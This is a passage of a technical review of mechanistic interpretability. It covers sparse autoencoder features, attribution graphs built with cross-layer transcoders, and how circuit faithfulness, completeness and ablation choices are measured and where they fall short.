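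Features may still be easier to understand. Human raters found the Pythia features significantly more interpretable than neurons, using the same broad definition of a neuron. In sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues found features that respond to a singular or plural noun, features that detect where the inserted clause begins or ends, and features that favour a singular or plural verb. Together, they give a plausible account of how the subject's number reaches the verb. However, to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues had to accept a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit still had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma.

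### From a node's label to its role

People usually label a node by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This shows when the node is active, but later parts of the network may use it for something else or not use it at all. Unit d in the small network would get the label "x is 1" and match it on every input, but it has no effect on the output. A feature in a circuit was at least selected for its estimated effect. That effect doesn't show that the label is right, because a feature that is active on plural nouns might affect the verb through something else it responds to.

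The choice of examples also influences the label. Cao and colleagues take their patches only from images that the network classified as bees, so a neuron they associate with petals might respond to something different in images of other classes. Marks and colleagues admit that labels can vary between annotators and between tasks. Automatic labelling is more consistent but has a similar weakness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used a language model to write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and chose among them by how well they predicted the neuron's activations. A description can predict activations well without explaining how the neuron affects later parts of the network.

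Error nodes have no labels. Suppose the sparsity penalty lowers the small network's feature from 1 to 0.9 at x = 1. The error is then 0.1 in each of a, b and d. If we set the feature to 0 and leave the error in place, y is 2.2 instead of 2, so the error alone can produce a fifth of the difference in y between the two inputs. If we remove only the error, a and b are both 0.9 and y stays at 3. Removing an error node therefore may not change the output, even though the node carries information that the network can use.

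In the agreement tasks, the labelled features seem to be necessary. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb by ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit, even with every error term left in place, so the error terms couldn't do the task alone. In their SHIFT experiment, they ablated features that a person had judged irrelevant to someone's profession, many of them related to gender. This greatly reduced a classifier's reliance on gender, as one would expect from the features' labels, while ablating random features had almost no effect.

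Researchers also test labels by steering, in which they multiply a node's activation by some factor and check whether the output changes as the label suggests. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* claims that steering sparse autoencoder features can control a model's behaviour precisely, but Goodfire is a company describing its own tools.

The most detailed test, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, steered neurons instead of autoencoder features. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution scores on this question, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state. Steering each of the other groups also changed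 the top answer in line with its label, except for the "state" group, which didn't change it.

The test was somewhat easy to pass, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and could use any factor between −4 and 4 for each group. A result on a single neuron is more convincing because it covers a set of 50 such questions. The neuron was described as active on the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This suggests that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital, which its description leaves out.

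## How does an attribution graph explain one output of a language model?

An attribution graph traces one output token of a language model, on one prompt, back through the features that contributed to it. The sparse autoencoder features from the previous section are hard to use as nodes because each autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, and MLP layers, whose neurons are nonlinear, usually lie between two such places. Researchers can then only estimate how much one feature influences another, as Marks and colleagues did with gradients.

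In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by replacing the MLP layers with a substitute in which one feature's influence on another is a simple multiplication. They tried the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic released in 2024. The core of the method comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who had already built graphs of this kind for single prompts.

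### Replacing the MLP layers

The substitute is a type of transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step of the computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, rather than rebuilding the activations it receives.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted output of the MLP layer there and of every later one. Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer l, aₗ for the feature activations and ŷₗ for the predicted MLP output. Then

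aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, for all k ≤ l.

E and D are tables of weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a sparsity penalty.

| Largest transcoder for | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
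| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps the model actually takes. In the longer graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

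The substitute can run alone, with its predictions replacing all the MLP outputs while the attention heads work as usual. Run this way, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by keeping only those that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute whose top token differs this often can't replace the model by itself. Errors in one layer also change the input to the next, so they can build up.

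### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the substitute to each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are how much each head attends to each token position, at their values from that run. They do the same with the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a component.

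All activations and logits now match the original model exactly, and the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left.

### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error terms, and candidate output tokens. A feature gets a separate node at each token position where it is active. The edge from a source s to a target t is

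A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t),

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the weight between them. This weight adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads. Along a route, the residual stream passes numbers on unchanged, and an attention head multiplies them by its frozen attention and its value and output weights. Routes through other features don't count, because they appear as separate edges. One backward pass for each target gives all the edges into it.

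The target's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ w(s → t).

(The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* leaves out aₛ, but the surrounding text describes the sum correctly.) If hₜ is above the threshold, it is also the target's activation. Each edge is again gradient times activation, but here the formula is exact because everything between two features is linear.

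We can build a substitute for the small network by treating p and q, the two ReLUs that compute min(1, a + b), as its MLP layer. The transcoder must output 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. A single feature, f = ReLU(a/2 + b/2), with an output weight of 1 does this perfectly.

| Edge at x = 1 | Source activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → f | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b → f | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
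| f → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c → y | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The edges into f add up to its activation of 1, and the edges into y add up to 3. If the sparsity penalty had lowered f to 0.9, the graph would also have an error node with an edge of 0.1 into y. That error is correct only for x = 1. If we used the same error for x = 0, y would be 2.1 instead of 2.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

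1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. Call the resulting table A.
2. Add up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and I is the identity matrix.
3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output logits in B, and keep the highest until they account for 80% of the total.
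4. Do the same for the remaining edges, with a limit of 98%.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. It lowers the graph's completeness by about 20%. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

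| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is a property of the graph, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that these 55 nodes could reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour if everything else were ablated. The ranking also ignores the signs of the edges, so two large edges that cancel each other both count as influential.

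In the small network, c has an influence of 2/3 on y, f has 1/3, and a and b have 1/6 each. The default limit would keep c and f and drop a and b, leaving no link between the input and the output. Real graphs have many more nodes, and the limit is less likely to remove everything that matters, but it tends to keep nodes like c. For example, Ameisen and colleagues mention features in addition prompts that represent only that the prompt is a maths problem. The model needs these features, but they don't explain which number it gives.

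### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

In their main example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised the acronym. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so the model had to combine three initials in one step.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place. These promote features for saying "DAG", which raise the logit of that token. Features that represent being inside an acronym, or following an N at the start of one, also raise this logit. Each of these sets of features also has a direct edge to the output.

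These groups depend partly on the researchers' judgment. Three features were active on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts of the word. All three had positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one "supernode". They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

They tested the paths by reversing the sign of a group's activations in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and the features for saying "DA" weakened when they reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. But reversing the group for the letter A had little effect on the final logit. That group contained only one feature, and they saw a visible effect when they multiplied its activation by −5.

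The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend, which the graph can't show.

### Does the substitute work the same way?

The error terms guarantee that the adjusted substitute matches the model on the prompt being studied. Even a substitute built from a transcoder with random weights would match, though its error terms would be large.

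Small errors also don't show that a transcoder computes its output the way the network does. In the small network, a transcoder with the feature f = ReLU(d) would also be exact on both inputs, because d always equals x. It would need no error terms, and its sparsity penalty would be the same as before. Its graph would run from d through f to y and leave out a and b. If we set d to 0, the substitute gives y = 2, but the network still gives 3. The earlier transcoder, which reads a and b, is closer to the network's computation but doesn't match it either. If we set only a to 0, that transcoder gives 2.5, and the network gives 3.

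To find out whether the mechanism is the same, researchers have to change something in both models and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues did this in several ways:

- They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence according to the graph was 0.72.
- They compared the same features' effects on the model's output with three predictors. Influence over all paths predicted the effects better than direct edges did, and direct edges did better than activation.
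- They changed activations in the substitute and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The squared error was about 40% of the size of the change. Both measures became much worse over further layers.

The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging but probably overstates the agreement. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers at their changed values, while keeping attention frozen. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph, because both come from the same weights. Indirect effects in later layers are the real test of the graph's predictions, and the third experiment is the most worrying on this point. The sizes of the effects diverged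 more than their directions, and larger transcoders did slightly worse.

The tests of particular paths were also easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push activations well below zero before the output changed. They describe this validation as "very coarse".

Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, which has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. Both results fit the separation into two kinds of path, but the account of what happens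 along the last-digit path did not fully predict the answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was the Dallas question from the previous section, which other researchers later studied using single neurons. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

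In the graph, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas". Together with features for saying a capital, the "Texas" features promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they intervened, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

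They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they ran the original prompt again, suppressing the "Texas" features and switching on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce the capital of another state. The evidence also doesn't depend on the substitute being accurate, since the answer came from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important kind of validation.

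### Explaining where attention goes

Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing why the model attended to that letter.

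Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published an extension four months later. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying its query with that position's key. If both residual streams are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

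Here fᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query's position, gⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key's position, and W combines the head's query and key weights. A second calculation measures how much each head contributed to an edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Another set of heads had earlier marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, by matching first names with the titles before them. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change so many heads probably because others compensate when one stops attending, much as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

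In the multiple-choice question, attention heads attend to the right option because features on that option mark it as a correct answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues could not find out how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide most of what feeds into these features.

Researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. Much the same kinds of features on the word "banana" fed into a feature for plausible properties when the colour was yellow and a feature for contradictory statements when it was red. Different attention heads carried the information, with one set attending when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from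 yes to no. A graph that held attention patterns fixed would have shown nearly the same sources for both answers.

In this extension, the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. As a result, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the method loses the main advantage of transcoders.

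The formula also explains only a head's score for a position, while the attention that position receives depends on the other positions' scores too. With only two positions, one that scores 2 gets about 88% of the attention if the other scores 0, but 50% if the other also scores 2. Explaining why a head attended to one position can therefore require explaining why the others scored lower, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

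### Suppressed features and other gaps

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the graph would have to show an inactive feature, and the model has tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Like patching, this method requires the researcher to think of a suitable comparison.

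The transcoder may have no suitable features for unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a garbled request for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause.

Features can also be too narrow. In a set of 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on every prompt, so the model had no single feature for saying that word. Such narrow features make it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

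Goel, Kauvar and Turner, who describe attribution graphs as part of routine work, point out that such analyses rely on knowing what each component represents. The addition example suggests how easily people get this wrong. Ameisen and colleagues concluded from ordinary text that a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct the label only because they could check the feature on every two-digit sum.

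Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they think they captured only a small part of the mechanism even in those cases. The estimate depends on their judgement of what counts as insight and on which prompts they tried, so it may not hold for other models or tasks. It also predates the work on attention.

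### A replication on a known task

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, for which researchers had already worked out much of the circuit by hand. In that circuit, certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the start year and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59% token accuracy, and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

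Some of the most influential features promoted later years, but they didn't behave much like the known neurons. The strongest one for the answer 18 favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another contributed only when the start year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active on the "and" of "pros and cons".

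Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant, interpretable features, but that they give a less clean picture than the known circuit. One reason may be that the graph covers a single prompt, and a feature that works like a lookup table for the year 1711 would matter less in an average over many years. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the neurons it replaces. Goodfire compared the features' contributions and the texts that activate them but did not ablate the features in GPT-2, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

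### Graphs for image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to FLUX.1, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. In its early blocks, text and image have separate MLP layers and exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each text and image MLP layer in 16 of these blocks, and gave each transcoder the current step as an additional input.

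Their graphs explain a single feature at one step, such as a feature for red regions, rather than the whole image. Error terms are a bigger problem here than in the text examples. When the target was an image feature, the features in a pruned graph supplied 46% of that feature's input and error nodes 30%.

In the graphs for 20 image features, text accounted for 89.9% of the contributions at the first of the four steps and 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

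Mazur and colleagues also made some progress with suppression. They broke down each feature's input before the threshold, which is possible even when the feature is inactive, and found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features did so in only 2.8% of pictures, but doing both did so in 36.1%. They acknowledge that the strengths of the interventions also differed between these experiments, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the suppressing feature.

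Mazur and colleagues' most useful experiment tested whether the graph picks better features than simpler methods do. FLUX.1 tends to paint things in their usual colour, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. They suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose in different ways. A person who didn't know the method judged the pictures, 240 for each row.

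| How they chose the three text features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None (red feature only) | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

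The graph's features produced the right colour more often than those chosen by co-activation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects overall, although the strawberry was lost in all 30 pictures when the prompt asked for a blue one. The interventions were extreme, multiplying activations by −80. On this model, the compute-intensive graph did only a little better than a method based on recorded activations. The gap was wider on two other image generators, where the graph's features corrected the colour in 81.9% and 65.7% of the pictures that had shown the bias, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation. However, only another AI model judged the pictures from those two generators.

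## How is a graph tested against the network?

Suppressing a feature or replacing a head's output tests one part of a graph. To test a whole circuit, researchers leave it running, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the circuit carries out the behaviour, the behaviour should persist without the rest of the network.

### Faithfulness

The usual score for this test is faithfulness. Write m(full) for the output measure when the whole network runs on the clean prompt, m(corrupted) for its value on the corrupted prompt, and m(circuit) for its value when only the circuit carries clean information. Then

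faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full) − m(corrupted)).

Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone gives 3. Its faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The full network scores 1, and a circuit that recovers nothing scores 0. A circuit that gave a logit difference of 5 would score 1.2, which is as far from the full network's score as 0.8 is. It might score that high because it left out heads that lower the right name's logit, such as the Negative Name Movers.

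Researchers don't all use this formula, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Wang and colleagues got the 87% for their indirect-object circuit by dividing its logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a corrupted score. With the numbers above, their formula would give 3/4, or 0.75. Marks and colleagues subtracted the score of a model with every node set to its average.

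The choice of prompts also limits what a score means. Punzo and colleagues required their circuits for predicting a person or a thing to reach 85% faithfulness, but evaluated them only on sentence pairs where the model showed the intended preference, which were 45% to 50% of the pairs for each of their four models. The restriction is reasonable, because there is no behaviour to recover on the other pairs, but it means the circuits don't explain the models' failures.

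### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism, as the circuit containing only *a* did in the small network. It can also include parts that do nothing. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit for missing parts with a completeness test and for unnecessary parts with a minimality test.

To state the two tests exactly, let C be the circuit, M the full network and K any set of parts inside C. Then m(C ∖ K) is the output measure when we ablate K and everything outside C, and m(M ∖ K) is the output measure when we ablate only K.

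- Completeness: m(C ∖ K) ≈ m(M ∖ K) for every K.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some K for which ablating v as well clearly changes m(C ∖ K).

When K is empty, the first condition requires the circuit and the network to give the same output, as faithfulness does. Other choices of K test whether their outputs still match after the units in K are ablated from both. The table shows the results of both conditions for the small network at x = 1, where a unit is ablated by setting it to its value at x = 0.

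| Circuit | Faithfulness | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | no | yes |
| a, b | 1 | yes | yes |
| a, b, d | 1 | yes | no |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | yes | no |

Faithfulness can't distinguish these four circuits. Completeness rules out the one without b, and minimality rules out those with parts that have no effect under this ablation. We also need minimality to rule out the whole network, which is always faithful and complete. Removing a or b alone has no effect, but both pass the minimality test because it lets us remove K first.

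A full test of completeness is rarely practical. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Punzo and colleagues used checks that take less computation. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring edges in the full model lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while ablating other sets of 20 edges lowered it much less. When they removed the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong replacement. This is some evidence that the circuits don't omit a backup like b, but it depends on the search being able to find one.

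### The choice of ablation

All three tests depend on what researchers put in place of the ablated parts. The table shows the output of the small network at x = 1, where y is normally 3.

| Units replaced | With 0 | With their average | With their x = 0 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The averages of a and b are both 0.5, and their sum, 1, is just enough to bring the first term to its limit. Mean ablation therefore makes a and b look irrelevant at x = 1. If we set all four units to their averages, y is still 3, so even an empty circuit would match the network on this input. Testing the same ablation on x = 0 would expose the problem, because it gives 3 where the network gives 2.

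Unit c matters only if we replace it with 0, as in the first section, because the other two replacements keep whatever is constant.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they replaced nodes, edges or whole paths, what values they put in, and whether they did so at every token position. Some noised a clean run and others denoised a corrupted one. Miller and colleagues then scored the indirect-object circuit again with different choices:

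- Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- Using values from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only where the circuit doesn't include them, gave lower scores.
- Calculating the averages from more prompts gave higher scores.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.

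Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions matches their claim most closely. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such a result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.3. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3.5/4.1, or about 85%. Dividing first gives (80% + 300%)/2 = 190%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the real circuit when they divided first. Punzo and colleagues also divide first, which may partly explain why one of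 their circuits in Llama 3.2 3B has a faithfulness of 1.54. That circuit made the right choice on 95% of pairs, compared with 100% for the full model.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with small transformers made by Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights. One program calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge in the resulting network supplies only token positions, which are the same for every input. Like c, this edge matters if we set it to zero but not if we patch it from another input.

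Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, then evaluated three search methods that relied on patching. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit by patching and made every method work on edges, and all three then recovered it perfectly. Some of the methods' apparent errors therefore came from a mismatch between two definitions of the true circuit.

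Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task and a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. I think they are right, so a faithfulness score is incomplete without a description of the ablation used to measure it.

### Why scores vary between prompts

An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the indirect-object prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They warn that a circuit can match the model on average because very high and very low scores cancel out.

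In their June 2026 study of variance, Wu and colleagues distinguish this variation from two other kinds, since the circuit can also change when researchers draw new prompts from the same source or when they reword the prompts. The three kinds have different causes, and only the variation between draws has a clear remedy.

To measure that variation, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit in each. They divided the number of edges that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. CEAP, their modification of EAP-IG, produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

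The CEAP paper attributes the improvement to how CEAP weights the steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher score to the branch whose removal changes the output more. The paper proves that EAP-IG can get this order wrong. The proof covers only sums, and a transformer combines its branches in more complicated ways, so the experiments are still needed to support the method.

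CEAP doesn't help with rewording, because the model uses different circuits for different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues tried language models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that these would reuse one circuit for several templates. The circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have just used the same parts for more purposes. The differences between circuits also make them unreliable for controlling a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues used edges found on another sentence to patch a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs.

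They attribute the extreme scores on single prompts mostly to arithmetic. The denominator of the faithfulness score is the difference between the full model's clean and corrupted outputs. If that difference is 0.01, an error of 0.2 in the circuit's output shifts the score by 20. On one real prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a score 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit's score was about 80 away. Prompts with small denominators tended to have the worst scores, even though the circuit's output was usually closer to the model's on these prompts than on others.

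Wu and colleagues therefore call this variation largely benign. That seems fair for scores in the thousands of percent, but their analysis suggests that the division is only part of the problem. On prompts where the model's output changes little, the importance scores are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total importance. The error on those prompts is small in absolute terms, but the circuit still explains less of what the model does.

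### Pass marks and circuit size

Researchers often report the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, and the level they choose can determine which of two models appears simpler. Elimadi showed this in September 2026 by further training two copies of GPT-2 small on the same ordinary text. During one copy's training, an attack also slightly changed the numbers representing its tokens, in directions that made its predictions worse. Both copies still chose the right name on more than 99% of indirect-object prompts.

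Elimadi ranked the edges of both models with EAP-IG and added them in order until the circuit reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

With a pass mark of 70%, the standard model seems to have the smaller circuit. At 85%, the mark that Punzo and colleagues used, the models tie. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 edges, which is eight times as many as the other model and nearly half of the 32,491 in the whole graph.

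Elimadi tested only circuit sizes that double from 1,000 edges upwards, so the real ratios could differ a good deal from those in the table. At 90%, the standard model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, while the other model needs at most 1,000. The direction of the result is more certain, because it held for all six adversarially trained models and for another pair trained on different text. However, this was the only task on which the two kinds of model performed equally well.

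The table also gives the size of the smallest circuit found using EAP-IG's ranking, and a different ranking might reach 95% in the standard model with far fewer edges. Adversarial training might make the gradients a better guide to which edges matter without making the mechanism smaller.

Averaging faithfulness over circuit sizes reverses the two models' order at 90% and 95%, so the ranking depends on the measure. The area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to be a circuit, but that limit is a convention.

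### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can avoid relying on faithfulness by testing a search method on a network whose circuit they built themselves. Tracr compiles transformers of this kind, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses compiled transformers as templates for training more realistic ones.

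Each part of the compiled circuit was assigned to a part of the new network. During training, matching parts in both were patched with their values from the same second input, and the new network was penalised if its output then differed from the circuit's. This alone still allowed parts of the network outside the circuit to affect the output, so the unassigned parts were also patched and any change in the output was penalised. The main networks were trained until they passed both tests on every validation input.

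The collection has 86 networks, including one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. On the 16 main networks, ACDC separated true edges from others significantly better than Subnetwork Probing and plain EAP did. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing on circuits found by hand, and the difference was much less clear.

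Plain EAP may have done poorly partly because of how these networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because of the long training, and small gradients would make a method that relies on gradients at a single point less accurate. The known circuits are also correct only for some ablations. Gupta and colleagues found that only parts inside the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other parts did too under zero ablation.

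Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models. This is generally plausible because each InterpBench network is tiny and does only one task, but the small gradients could make a method fail there for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. It is even harder to infer from success on InterpBench that a method will work on large models.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues ranks methods by how faithfully their circuits represent a model's behaviour. Methods that calculate attributions or learn masks did best. A second part tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable. Supervised methods did best there, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the individual values in the activations.

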